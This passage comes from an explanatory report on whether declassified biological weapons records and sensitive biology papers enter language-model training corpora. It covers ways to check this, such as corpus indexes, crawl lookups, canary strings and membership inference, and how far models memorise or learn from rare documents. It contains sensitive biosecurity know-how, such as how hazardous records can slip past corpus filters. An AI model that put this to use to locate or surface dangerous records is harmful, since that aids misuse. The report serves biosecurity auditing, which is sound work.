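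Scanned papers can get into a corpus this way too. *PubMed-OCR* (2026) ran commercial OCR on 209,500 articles from PubMed Central and released the results. The dataset is meant partly for systems that analyse page layout, but anyone could add its 1.3 billion words to a training corpus.

A document can therefore be missing from the usual web corpora and still be available to train on. Langlais and colleagues assembled about two trillion tokens from public-domain and openly licensed sources, including libraries, government records and scientific papers. Less than 2% of the pages overlapped when they compared their collection with the thousand largest sites in FineWeb, Hugging Face's main corpus of web pages. The collection includes about 407 billion tokens of government material, which shows that developers are willing to collect official records in bulk. Most of this material is financial,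 legal and administrative, so it does not show that old weapons reports have entered a corpus.

Since 2004, a group of libraries and other institutions has archived US federal government websites at the end of every presidential term. The PDFs that Huang and colleagues made searchable all came from the 2020 archive, and processing them cost about $1,500. They built a search engine, but a developer could use the same public archive to build a training corpus. The archive may also preserve reports that agencies have since removed from their own sites.

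### Turning database records into prose

Files that filters usually reject can still enter a corpus if someone rewrites them. Wikidata, the database behind many of Wikipedia's fact boxes, stores each fact as a string of codes. In the collection that Langlais and colleagues assembled, one of these strings appears as "Franz Liszt country of citizenship Kingdom of Hungary". A language model can learn much more easily from that phrase than from the codes.

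Seo, Hwang and colleagues (2026) did the same for a wide range of biological databases in *TheBioCollection*. The Korean company Trillion Labs led the project, and the corpus appeared in July 2026. It contains 52.6 billion tokens about small molecules, proteins, genetic sequences and cells. Its sources include UniProt, the main public protein database; PubChem, a database of chemicals; and a set of reactions taken from American patents. The team used only public resources that allow commercial use.

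The team first used software to turn each database record into a short, plain-language description of what its values mean. The software kept any genetic or protein sequence in the text, between markers that separated it from the English. Standard biology programs then calculated further properties, which the software added as sentences. The team also linked records from different databases, so that one passage could describe a protein, the compounds that bind to it and how a cell responds. Finally, the team turned some of the data into questions with answers that a program can check.

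The team then further trained an existing language model on the corpus, along with PubMed papers and bioRxiv and medRxiv preprints that are not counted in the 52.6 billion tokens. The model's overall score on a matching set of biology tests more than doubled, and its general language ability barely changed. The team wrote many of the test tasks in a format similar to the training data, so some of the gain may reflect practice with the format. But the result weakens the assumption that language models can't learn from a database that isn't written in prose.

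The linking step could also produce the compilation effect, because Judd's warning about combined government datasets applies equally to a corpus builder who joins pathogen records into single passages.

### Tracing decoy pages into a released corpus

The figures so far describe whole collections, but *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, November 2026) followed particular web pages from their original site to a finished corpus. Some website owners who object to AI training run "tarpits", programs that feed crawlers an endless maze of computer-generated pages. These decoys can be traced because their rambling text is easy to recognise. The study looked for pages from eight sites whose addresses people had disclosed on Reddit, and found that Common Crawl had stored decoys from three of them in the first half of 2026.

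Most of the stored pages came from a maze run on a tool called Nepenthes. The researchers' own reproduction of the FineWeb pipeline kept 3.0% of these pages. They also checked the real FineWeb, which at the time included crawls up to June 2025. Two of those crawls had captured 36 pages from the maze. The researchers found one maze page among the more than 443 million FineWeb documents from those two crawls, and its timestamp matched Common Crawl's copy to the second.

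One page out of 36 is close to what a 3.0% rate would predict, but the sample is too small to confirm that rate. Finding exactly one page would also be unsurprising if the true rate were 1% or 8%. The study does show that a page nobody meant as useful text can pass through every stage and end up in a corpus that developers use.

The rate for official documents could be much higher or lower, because whether a page was kept depended heavily on its format. Another tarpit, built by a blogger, produced neat paragraphs, and the reproduced FineWeb pipeline kept 69% of its pages. When Zhang and colleagues used the same format for their own nonsense text, the pipeline kept 92%. Removing the full stop at the end of each paragraph cut that to 16%.

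Corpus filters can reject technical writing more often than nonsense. The FineWeb pipeline kept only 0.3% of a sample of software documentation, mainly because it requires most words to contain a letter. The C4 pipeline, which doesn't use that rule, kept 55%. FineWeb's filters might likewise reject a government report full of figures but easily accept its press release. A report that exists only as a PDF has almost no chance of entering FineWeb, which consists of ordinary web pages, but it could enter one of the PDF corpora.

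### The chance that at least one copy gets in

Suppose, for illustration, that a crawler has a 50% chance of collecting a copy of a document, software has an 80% chance of extracting the text from a collected copy, and the extracted text has a 10% chance of passing the filters. The chance that the copy enters the corpus is then 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.04, or 4%.

If ten websites each host a copy, and each copy independently has a 4% chance of getting into the corpus, the chance that at least one gets in is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 34%. Removing duplicates would not change this figure, because it leaves one copy in place.

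Real copies contain the same text, so their outcomes are not independent. If a filter rejects one for having too many numbers, it will probably reject them all. If the ten copies share the same result at the filters but are independent before that, at least one will almost certainly reach the filters. The text then has only a 10% chance of passing, so the overall chance falls from 34% to about 10%. If all ten are also copies of the same bad scan, they will succeed or fail together at extraction too, and the chance drops to about 8%. If they are also on one website that the crawler either copies or skips as a whole, the chance falls to 4%, the same as for a single copy.

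Copies that differ in form have closer to independent chances of entering a corpus. A scan, a typed version on a web page and a journal article that repeats the main findings will run into different problems, so three such copies may improve the odds more than ten identical files. A copy in a bulk collection such as PubMed Central can matter even more, because it doesn't depend on the general crawl and may arrive as clean text.

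## How can anyone check whether released biological data is in a corpus, and what have checks found?

How to check depends on what the developer has published. If the training corpus is public, a researcher can search it for the document. If only the model's weights are public, the researcher has to infer whether the document was in the corpus from how the model responds to its text. The companies behind the strongest chatbots usually publish neither, so outsiders have to rely on web archives, the chatbot's answers and any disclosures the law requires.

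### Searching an open corpus

A corpus of trillions of words is too large to read through for each query, so researchers first build an index that records, for every word, which documents contain it and where. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025) describes an index of 1.5 terabytes of web text in German, French, Italian and Swiss German, which a Swiss project had selected for training a language model. Most searches took milliseconds. A user can search for an exact phrase, allow for misspellings or combine several terms, and see the passage around each match.

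Earlier studies of harmful text had mostly relied on samples, one of which covered 1% of the files in Common Crawl. A 1% sample is enough to estimate how common hate speech is, but it has a 99% chance of missing a document that appears only once.

In *Getting Your Indices in a Row*, Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025) indexed 8.6 trillion of the 15.2 trillion tokens used to train Apertus, a fully open Swiss model. The work, including trial runs, took less than 0.1% of the computing power used to train Apertus. Any developer that can train a large model therefore has enough computing power to index its corpus.

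To check whether an indexed corpus contains the garden's tulip report, someone could search for "Harbour Lantern" within a few words of "chapel cellar". This should find a clean copy, but the searcher would still have to read the match, because it might be a columnist's summary. If the search finds nothing, the report could still be there, because text recognition software may have garbled both phrases or the crawler may have saved only the opening pages. The Apertus index also leaves out 6.6 trillion tokens. It includes whole datasets that the developers only sampled, so a match shows that a document was available for training but doesn't quite prove that they used it.

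### Looking up an address in a crawl archive

Common Crawl publishes a free, searchable list of the web addresses in each of its archives. Each entry gives the capture time, file type and location of the stored copy. A check should include opening that copy, because the crawler may have saved an error message, a log-in page or only the first part of a long PDF.

A successful lookup proves that the archive holds a copy, but most archived pages never reach a finished corpus. Some corpora keep each document's original address and capture time, which lets a researcher match it to the archived copy. Zhang and colleagues used this method to trace a decoy page from a website to FineWeb. An unsuccessful lookup proves less, because the same document may be at another address, in a bulk collection or in a company's private crawl.

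The method suits an agency checking on its own files, since it already has their addresses. The agency can also check its server logs for AI companies' crawlers, many of which identify themselves by name when they request a page, although a crawler can give a false name or none.

### Canary strings

A canary string is a unique marker, usually a long run of random characters, that a publisher puts in a document. Developers can search their corpora for the string and drop every file that contains it. If they don't, someone can later test whether the model has learned the string, which it would be very unlikely to produce by chance.

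The test can have a known error rate. Suppose a publisher generates 1,000 random strings, picks one at random, puts it in a report and keeps the other 999 secret. After an open-weight model comes out, the publisher measures the probability the model assigns to each string. If the model never trained on the published string, that string has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first. Ranking first is therefore strong evidence that the string was in the training data.

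Finding or not finding the canary string is weaker evidence about the report itself. Someone may have quoted the string on another page, or copied the report without it. Cleaning software may also delete a line of random characters while keeping the text around it. A string that appeared only once in the training data may be undetectable in the model's output. The string also keeps a document out of training data only if developers look for it. BIG-bench, a large public set of test questions for language models, carries a canary string, but OpenAI disclosed in 2023 that parts of BIG-bench had got into GPT-4's training data.

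For sensitive biology, a single standard marker would also create an attention hazard, because anyone with an indexed corpus could search for it and get a list of documents that experts considered dangerous. A separate random string for each document, shared privately with developers, would avoid this. Neither approach helps with old records, because nobody can add a marker to copies already in circulation.

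### Membership inference

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given text was in a model's training data. Training on a passage makes the model assign slightly higher probabilities to its words, so the tester runs the document through the model and combines the word probabilities into a score. A high score alone is weak evidence, because some text is easy to predict even without training on it. Better tests subtract the score that a reference model gives the same document. The reference model should be as similar as possible but not trained on the document. Both kinds of test need the word probabilities, which are available for open-weight models but not for most commercial chatbots.

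Even a fairly good test can give misleading results when few of the suspected documents were in the corpus. Suppose 200 of 1,000 documents (20%) were in the training data, and a test detects 60% of these members but wrongly flags 10% of the non-members. It flags 120 members and 80 non-members, so a flagged document has only a 60% chance of being a member. An unflagged document still has a 10% chance, because 80 of the 800 unflagged documents are members the test missed.

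Real tests on single documents perform much worse than this. According to *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025), the signal from each document gets weaker as models grow and train on larger datasets with fewer repetitions. For a while, published results also looked better than they were because of how researchers chose the documents. A popular benchmark used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members of the training data and articles from after 2023 as non-members, so the tests were mostly detecting the age of the articles. A simple program that used only which words an article contained, without access to the model, caught 94.7% of the members while wrongly flagging 5% of the non-members.

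Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, removed this problem by testing a version of a model saved partway through its training. Because the developers had shuffled the data, the documents the model had already seen should resemble those it hadn't reached yet. On Pythia, a family of open models trained on The Pile, six common tests did no better than chance at any size up to 2.8 billion parameters. The researchers didn't try methods that require training many reference models. These methods take a great deal of computation but have worked elsewhere.

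In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated a late stage of training, covering 50 billion tokens, for OLMo 2 1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute. They had first matched documents into 7,814 pairs by source, length and difficulty, then randomly chosen one from each pair to add to the training data. As a reference, they used the institute's original model, which had trained on the same data without the added documents. This reference was almost perfect, and better than any an outside tester would have.

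The main results come from 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model, with one document from each pair added to the training data once. Training on a document raised the average probability of each token by about 2%, and the added document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs. But documents varied so much that the test caught only 3.8% of those in the training data at a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of those outside it. A refined version of the score caught 8.8%. Without a reference model, no test caught more than 1.6%.

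The table compares the illustrative test with the 3.8% result. It gives the chance that a flagged document really was in the training data.

| Chance before the test | Illustrative test | Test by Banaei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 24% | 17% |
| 20% | 60% | 49% |
| 50% | 86% | 79% |

A negative result from the real test is nearly worthless. If the chance was 20% beforehand, it falls only to about 19.5%.

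Repetition makes detection much easier. The share of arXiv papers in the training data that were detected rose from 6% after one exposure to 14% after two, 41% after four and 79% after eight. These figures are rough because there were only about 100 pairs at each level. Removing duplicates from a corpus therefore makes it harder to prove what was in it. Detection also depends on the type of text. Using a separate threshold for each source, Banaei and colleagues detected 52% of short posts from a question-and-answer site but only 5.5% of full arXiv papers. Most reports that worry biosecurity experts are more like the papers than the posts.

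Training a model on similar documents makes it better at predicting documents outside its training data. The arXiv papers left out of training became about 4% more predictable per token because the model trained on many other arXiv papers. Training on a paper itself added only about another 2%. A model trained on thousands of virology articles may therefore give a high score to a virology report that was never in its corpus.

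The other concerns the version of the text. The team inserted some papers as source files and then tested the model with text extracted from the PDFs. The signal was about a third as strong (uncertainty range: a tenth to a half). An old report may exist as several scans and transcriptions, and a tester is unlikely to know which one a developer used.

Testing a whole collection is much easier, because the small effects add up. With the near-perfect reference, 13 matched pairs gave the test an 80% chance of detecting that a collection had been in the training data. With an earlier published version of the same model as the reference, the same chance required 87 pairs. But the comparison documents have to be of the same kind as the collection. When the team compared 13 arXiv papers that were not in the training data with posts from the question-and-answer site, the test wrongly identified them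 as training data more than 99.9% of the time.

A suitable comparison group is hard to find for declassified records. A 1950s laboratory report differs from a modern article in vocabulary, layout and subject, so the comparison group should consist of similar reports from the same period that have never been public. The agency that holds the archive may have some, but outside researchers won't.

### Asking the model questions

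A tester can also ask a model about a document's contents. Testers can do this with closed chatbots if web search is off. But as the tulip example showed, neither a correct answer nor a refusal proves whether the document was in the corpus.

Test scores can exaggerate knowledge too. WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test, is often used to measure biology knowledge related to biological threats. Each question has four options, so random guessing should score 25%. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) showed three models the answer options without the questions. The models still picked the right one 50–55% of the time, presumably from clues in the wording. All three answered the same 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly this way. A model the team trained scored 53% on the full test but 43% with those 405 questions removed.

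Questions about harmless oddities are more useful for identifying a source. If the tulip report misspells the head gardener's name and a chatbot repeats the misspelling, the report or a copy of it was probably in the training data. Reproducing a long, unusual passage word for word is stronger evidence, but models do this for only a small part of what they train on, so a document may have been in the training data even if a model fails to reproduce it.

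### What developers have to disclose

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to publish a summary of the content used to train them. The rule has applied to new models since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to comply for models released before then. Regulators have been able to enforce it since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

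The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires each company's summary to name the large public datasets it used and describe its own web crawling, including which crawlers it ran and when. The summary must also list the top 10% of internet domains the company scraped, ranked by amount of content. Smaller companies can list the top 5%, or 1,000 domains. The summary covers every stage of training but not documents that a model retrieves while answering.

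This helps researchers check sources but not individual documents. If a company names FineWeb, a researcher can search FineWeb. If it lists an agency's domain, the researcher learns only that the company used something from that site, which might be a press release or a weapons report. A small archive's website may not be large enough to be listed. Companies don't have to give the exact mix of sources, and the European Commission says its AI Office won't check whether a company used a specific piece of content. The Commission encourages companies to tell people with a legitimate interest, on request, whether they used protected works from a particular domain. This is voluntary and meant mainly for copyright holders, so a biosecurity office might have trouble relying on it.

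Compliance started slowly. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five summaries published by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. Enforcement had not yet begun, so this count is weak evidence of how companies have behaved since August.

California's AB 2013 has required a similar disclosure since January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems released or substantially modified since the start of 2022 that are available to people in California. The developer must post a high-level summary of its datasets that covers their sources or owners, the types and approximate number of data points, when the developer collected them and how it cleaned them, and whether they include copyrighted or personal information. The law doesn't mention dangerous information or require a list of domains. A developer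 could probably comply by writing that it used publicly available web pages and scientific literature, and a biosecurity researcher would learn almost nothing from that.

### How much biology and government text open corpora contain

O'Brien and colleagues made one of the largest counts of biology-related text while preparing to train models with and without it. Their main corpus contained about 410 million English web documents. They used a language model to extract 6,178 technical terms from the scientific papers behind WMDP-Bio, then counted the documents that contained at least two of the terms. These made up 8.42% of the corpus, or roughly 35 million documents.

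This figure doesn't measure how much of the corpus is dangerous, because the team deliberately made the list broad to miss as little as possible. The list includes ordinary scientific terms such as "bioinformatics", "vertebrate cells" and "inactivated vaccine". WMDP-Bio is also a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, so even a document that closely matches its subject is usually an ordinary research paper.

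A second filter, a small language model, greatly reduced the share. It scored each matching document, in sections if the document was long, and flagged it if any section scored above a set threshold. At one setting, the two filters together removed 0.94% of the main corpus. At a much more cautious setting, they removed about 5% of a smaller, more science-heavy collection used for the last stage of training. They still caught an article about how Covid affected oil prices and a Wikipedia page about a college basketball tournament that the pandemic had cut short. The team didn't measure the filters' accuracy on the corpus itself, because labelling enough documents would have been too much work. The true share of hazardous documents could therefore be far below 0.94%, but we can't tell how far from these figures.

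The same problem affects other kinds of harmful text. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, classified three million pages from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. Depending on the corpus, they labelled 2.1–4.1% of pages as harmful and another 3.4–10.6% as only discussing a harmful subject, as a news report or medical guide might. They had no category for biological threats.

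Altemir Mariñas and colleagues searched the Apertus data for 17 substances that appear in a book on chemical weapons. Almost three million English documents mentioned at least one. Most matches were for common chemicals with many everyday uses, and most of those were probably unrelated to weapons. But the team also found many documents in other languages that mentioned rarer substances clearly connected to weapons. A filter that only recognises English terms would miss them. The count can't show how many of these documents give instructions and how many are history, news or safety advice.

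The share of government and biomedical text depends heavily on who built the corpus. Government material makes up about a fifth of the collection that Langlais and colleagues assembled. Research papers from all fields make up 23% of the tokens in the mix that O'Brien and colleagues used for the last stage of training. In The Pile, from 2020, articles from PubMed Central made up about 14% of the data, and abstracts from PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, made up another 3%. A 2021 analysis of C4, led by Jesse Dodge of the Allen Institute, found about 34 million tokens from American military websites, or roughly 0.02% of the corpus. Developers have since changed their sources and filters, so the 2020 and 2021 percentages shouldn't be applied to current models.

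### Dual-use indicators in bioRxiv preprints

Researchers can also examine a source that corpus builders use, rather than a corpus itself, and estimate how much of it is sensitive. Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) did this for bioRxiv in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*. They collected 52,713 preprints from 2024 and 2025 and kept the 2,361 whose titles or abstracts contained terms from government lists of dangerous agents and research. They then had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 score the 1,000 most recent of these.

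The model scored each preprint from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria: nine on dual-use research, three on pathogens that might cause a pandemic, and five on the amount of risky technical detail. It scored each preprint three times, and the team flagged those that averaged at least 3 on any criterion. The team flagged 232 of the 1,000 preprints, including 13 that were flagged in all three groups of criteria.

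The 23% figure comes from preprints that had passed the keyword search, which removed more than 95% of the collection, so it doesn't apply to biology preprints as a whole. If the same rate held for all 2,361 that passed, the total would be about 550, or 1% of the original collection. This is only a rough estimate of how many preprints touch on these subjects. The scoring rules allowed a 3 if the type of experiment suggested a concern, even if the abstract reported no worrying result.

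The scores are not very reliable. The team measured how well GPT-4.1 agreed with itself across the three runs, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. No criterion reached 0.80, the usual standard for firm conclusions, and only eight of the 17 reached 0.67, the minimum for tentative ones. Agreement was lowest on the criteria about technical detail, which matter most for judging whether a paper would help someone cause harm. When the team gave the same preprints to a second OpenAI model, the average score was 0.19, compared with 1.16 from GPT-4.1. The paper also uses different names for several criteria in its reliability table and its definitions, which makes the results for individual criteria hard to interpret.

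No large group of human experts checked the results. Sharma and colleagues also gave the models only titles and abstracts, while the details needed to repeat an experiment are usually in the full text. They acknowledge these limits and say that a flag doesn't mean a preprint is dangerous. They did not test whether any of the 232 preprints were in a training corpus. Some bioRxiv preprints certainly have been, since Seo and colleagues trained a language model on them.

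### An audit of declassified records

None of these studies looked for declassified biological weapons records. The closest was the search for chemical names in the Apertus data, which counted mentions of substances rather than looking for particular documents. The studies don't show whether the reports that the Bush administration withdrew in 2002, or similar ones, are in a corpus.

An audit could settle whether open corpora contain declassified biological records, at modest cost. The auditors would compile a private list of these records with the archives that hold them, then draw a random sample that includes different forms, such as paper-only records, online scans and typed transcriptions. They would add harmless records of the same age from the same agencies, which they could use as public examples when explaining their methods.

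For each record, the auditors would look up its known URLs in Common Crawl, then search several corpora for short phrases from different parts of the record, allowing for scanning errors. At least one corpus would be made from PDFs and one from government collections. Someone with suitable expertise would read every match to see whether the corpus contains the full record, an excerpt or only a summary, and whether the technical parts are legible.

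The auditors would also need to know how often their search misses documents that are in the corpus. They could test it on old scanned documents they already know are there. If the search finds 90% of those, it probably misses about 10% of the others in the corpus. The sample should also be large enough to make a negative result meaningful. If a perfect search found none of 300 randomly chosen records, the auditors could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all the records on the list were in the corpus. With a search that finds 90%, the limit would be about 1.1%.

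People who check a corpus for this data should publish only totals for broad categories, since a list of the records they found would help others find those records. They should give the exact matches privately to the developers, who can then decide what to remove.

For closed models, the developers would have to run the search or let an auditor run it on their systems. The auditor could supply the phrases and receive only the counts, which would protect the company's data and most of the details about the records. If companies refused, an agency could still run a test with its next release of harmless historical records. It could pair similar records, publish one of each pair at random and hold back the other until new models come out. Membership inference on the whole collection could then show whether an open-weight model had trained on the published half. For a closed chatbot, the agency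 could ask about minor details that appear nowhere else and compare the answers for the two halves.

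## If a document is in the corpus, does the model learn what it says?

A model can train on a document and retain almost nothing from it, or retain its main finding but be unable to reproduce a single sentence. A model trained on the tulip report might reproduce a paragraph word for word, which researchers call verbatim memorisation. It might state a fact from the report, such as the eleven days, in different words. Or the report might contribute slightly to a skill the model learns from thousands of sources, such as advising gardeners on making bulbs flower early.

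### Word-for-word memorisation

A common test gives a model the first 32 tokens of a passage from its training data and checks whether it produces the next 32 exactly, so one changed word counts as a failure. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) applies this test to the Pythia models but questions whether such a strict rule gives a robust definition of memorization.

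*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) tested what causes memorisation by planting book passages, invented biographies and test questions in ordinary web text, then training models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters on the result. The researchers chose at random how many copies of each text to plant, from none to 256. Differences in memorisation between texts with more and fewer copies should therefore come from the copying, not from some texts being easier to learn.

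More copies led to more memorisation, and the larger model needed fewer. The same number of copies had less effect in a corpus of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion. In the smaller corpus, four copies of a Wikipedia passage measurably raised the probability that the larger model gave to the passage's words, but the word-for-word test detected no memorisation until there were 16 copies.

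Timing had a large effect on memorisation in the 1-billion-parameter models. When the team planted the texts only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorised them. Planting them only in the last quarter led to more memorisation than spreading the copies throughout training.

*Apertus* (2025) reports a hint of the opposite. Book passages from the first 9 trillion tokens of training seemed to leave a stronger trace than those from the next 3 trillion. But the model is a poor test of timing because it recited none of the planted passages, even after 128 exposures. Its developers had discouraged recitation by ignoring some words in each passage during training, so the model never learned an unbroken sequence. Wei and colleagues' result is stronger evidence, though their models were very small by commercial standards.

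Some large models have memorised whole books. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports recovering two complete novels, nearly word for word, from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised several books almost entirely, but that most models had memorised little of some other books. Famous novels probably appear in a corpus many times, as full copies and as quotations, but few government reports do.

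### Recall of facts

A model can learn a fact from many different sentences, so copies of one document are only part of its exposure to that fact. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that a fact's frequency in the corpus strongly predicts whether a model recalls it, and that this pattern appears early in training.

Researchers already knew by 2023 that models struggle with facts that few documents mention, and that larger models memorise more. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined frequency and size in one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, which ranged from broad fields with millions of publications to narrow ones with fewer than 50. Software then checked how accurate each reference was. For 16 open-weight models of known size, this formula fitted the scores:

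quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

P is the number of parameters, S is the number of publications on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the score between 0 and 1. The team estimated the constants α, β and γ from the results. Model size and the number of publications together explained 60% of the variation in the score.

In a simpler straight-line version, ten times as many parameters raised the score by about 0.22 in the Llama family, and ten times as many publications raised it by about 0.08 across all the families. A model a little over twice as large would therefore make up for a topic having a tenth as many publications, so models may do better on obscure topics as they grow. But the models could list any references, and probably listed well-known ones, so this is weaker evidence about any particular report.

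Facts also take time to spread. *KoAGE* (2026) tested models on recently coined Korean words. On one test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 71% on words from 2020 but 41% on words from 2024. Across five recent models, accuracy rose with the number of times a word appeared in a reference collection of text, and by 3.5 percentage points for each year the word had been in use before the model's training data ended. The reference collection only approximates the real training data, so some of the effect of age may be due to extra exposure.

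*LMEnt* (2025) found that frequency doesn't fully explain which facts a model learns and which it later forgets. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), models trained further on new documents made small, short-lived gains on rarely mentioned names, and never learned some of them. Wei and colleagues found that a model can learn one detail from a document and miss another.

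### A report that makes up two billionths of a corpus

Suppose a declassified report is 10,000 tokens long and appears three times in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, about the amount Meta used for Llama 3. The three copies total 30,000 tokens, or two billionths of the corpus.

If the report states a finding once, its three copies give the model three chances to learn it. Suppose that 300 papers and reviews restate another finding, each in a 50-token passage. Those passages total 15,000 tokens, half as many as the copies of the report, but they give the model 300 chances. They also vary the wording and connect the finding to related facts. A model is therefore much more likely to learn a finding that many papers restate than one that appears only in the report.

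Wei and colleagues' experiment suggests that three copies may have little effect. A text they planted once in their larger corpus was ten times as frequent as this report. If frequency were all that mattered, the report would need about 2,400 copies to match a text they planted 16 times in the smaller corpus. The number is probably lower for a leading commercial model, because larger models need fewer copies.

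A model can also store only a limited amount of what it trains on. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random strings, which a model can predict only by memorising them. They estimated that a model can store about 3.6 bits per parameter, where one bit records the answer to a yes-or-no question. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter, based on published estimates.

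A model with 8 billion parameters could store 3.6 gigabytes at 3.6 bits per parameter. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens takes up about 7 terabytes, nearly 2,000 times as much. If the model divided its capacity equally among those tokens, the three copies of the report would get about 58 bits, enough for seven letters of plain text. In a model with a trillion parameters, they would get about 7,200 bits, enough for 900 letters.

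Real models do not divide their capacity equally across their training data, as the memorised novels show, so they could still learn a striking sentence from the report. But they can't store most of that data in detail.

### Paraphrases and synthetic rewrites

When reviews, textbooks and news articles restate a finding, it appears more often in the corpus. Developers now add more restatements by having a language model rewrite documents from the corpus as summaries, explanations or questions and answers, then training on this synthetic text as well.

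In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of teaching a model the contents of a fixed set of documents. They started with Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on obscure facts from Wikipedia and on details from companies' financial filings. In the last method in the table, a model generated study strategies for each document, such as drawing analogies or linking facts, and used them to write new text.

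| Further training text | Wikipedia questions correct | Financial questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 4% |
| Original documents, repeated | 16% | 18% |
| Paraphrases | 26% | 44% |
| Questions and answers | 48% | 44% |
| Varied study texts | 63% | 66% |

On the Wikipedia questions, training on the varied texts worked almost as well as giving the original model the relevant documents to read, which produced a score of 66%. However, this training concentrated on a chosen collection. When the team added 16 times as many Wikipedia articles, recall fell substantially until they changed the training settings. A report that a developer happens to rewrite along with billions of other pages would get much less emphasis.

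Exact repetition can teach a model a string of words without teaching it to use the fact in other contexts. Wei and colleagues tested this by replacing identical copies of the invented biographies with paraphrases. When there were many copies, paraphrasing made their larger model better at recalling details from the person's name alone. But paraphrasing did not always help, as models trained on reworded test questions failed to answer the original versions.

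Rewriting can also lose information. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AFCS*, checked how many facts from Wikipedia articles survived in synthetic text. Two common methods kept 73% and 77% of the facts overall, but only 61% and 67% in articles with at least 100 facts. Both methods tended to drop table rows, list items and names mentioned in passing, and to reduce exact dates to years. A rewrite of a technical report might therefore repeat its conclusion many times but omit the measurements behind it.

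The team's own method first extracts individual facts, then generates text about each one. It kept 85% of the facts, and models that trained on the results improved most on little-known subjects. For subjects whose Wikipedia pages get 100 to 1,000 views a month, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 12% to 21%, compared with 15% after ordinary rewriting. Its accuracy on the most popular subjects didn't improve. The team used only English Wikipedia, so the method might work less well on scientific papers.

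Rewriting can therefore weaken the argument that a document is too rare to matter. If a developer keeps one copy of the tulip report and generates ten new texts that all mention the eleven days, the figure appears in the training data eleven times. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a method that does this deliberately for small collections. Ordinary further training on the documents proved ineffective, so the method first expands them into a larger synthetic corpus.

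### Skills that combine many sources

To help someone work out why an experiment failed, a chatbot may need to combine facts that no single document contains. Repeating one document in the training data does little to improve this skill. Wei and colleagues found that adding a single copy of some test questions to the training data was enough to improve models' answers to those questions. On other questions from the same tests, these models mostly did no better than models trained on none of the questions.

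A wide range of examples helps more. Morris and colleagues found that models memorise individual examples until they run out of capacity, then begin to learn patterns that apply to many examples. Model size also helps. Researchers established in 2020 that larger models predict text better on average, though an average does not show which skills improved.

Models can learn some biological skills from ordinary papers. Before using their converted databases, Seo and colleagues trained a version of their model on general text and about 54 billion tokens of biomedical papers and preprints. The base model had not been trained on a dedicated biology collection. The overall score on their biology tests rose from 0.223 to 0.385, and the team attributes much of the gain to the scientific text. They added this text near the end of training, when they expected it to have the most effect, but did not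 test whether adding it earlier would have worked as well.

When thousands of papers contribute to a skill, adding or removing one report usually makes little difference. Filtering out a whole subject is a better test of how much a skill depends on the corpus, and a later section covers experiments that do this.

### Sequences and tables of measurements

Prose usually repeats important facts, and the surrounding words help explain them. A table of measurements may appear only once, and if nothing else predicts its numbers, the model has to memorise each one. A thousand unpredictable three-digit measurements would take about 10,000 bits to store, more than the report's equal share of a trillion-parameter model. A sentence that summarises the table, such as "Harbour Lantern flowered first in every trial", would take far fewer.

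DNA and protein sequences contain general patterns, but these are harder to learn than patterns in prose. DNA has no readable words or grammar, and the effect of one stretch can depend on another far away. *GenomeQA* (Long, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models from 2025 on 5,200 questions about pieces of DNA. The best, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, answered 61% of the four-option questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing.

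Indirect questions were much harder. On four-option questions about where a protein attaches to DNA, GPT-5.1 was right 64% of the time when the question named the protein, but only 27% when it described the protein's role instead. The team also examined 200 of Gemini's errors and found that in 13% the model had lost track of the letters in the sequence, sometimes citing a stretch of DNA that was not there.

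Some newer models are much better with proteins. Tu (2026), in *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, gave models the start of little-studied bacterial proteins and tested whether they could predict the next amino acid, the unit proteins are built from. Famous proteins would have been a poor test because their sequences also appear in articles. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did better than every open protein model in the comparison, and Claude Opus 5.5 matched one of the largest. Both failed when Tu shuffled the sequences. They succeeded even on protein families that no paper had discussed, so Tu infers that Anthropic trained them on a large number of sequences.

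The two Claude models could also predict proteins first made public in August 2026, after the models' training data ended. None of these proteins closely resembled an earlier one, so the models must have learned general patterns and not just memorised individual sequences. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models showed no sign of this ability. But OpenAI found that GPT-6 models can design proteins, so a model can do useful work with proteins without doing well on Tu's test.

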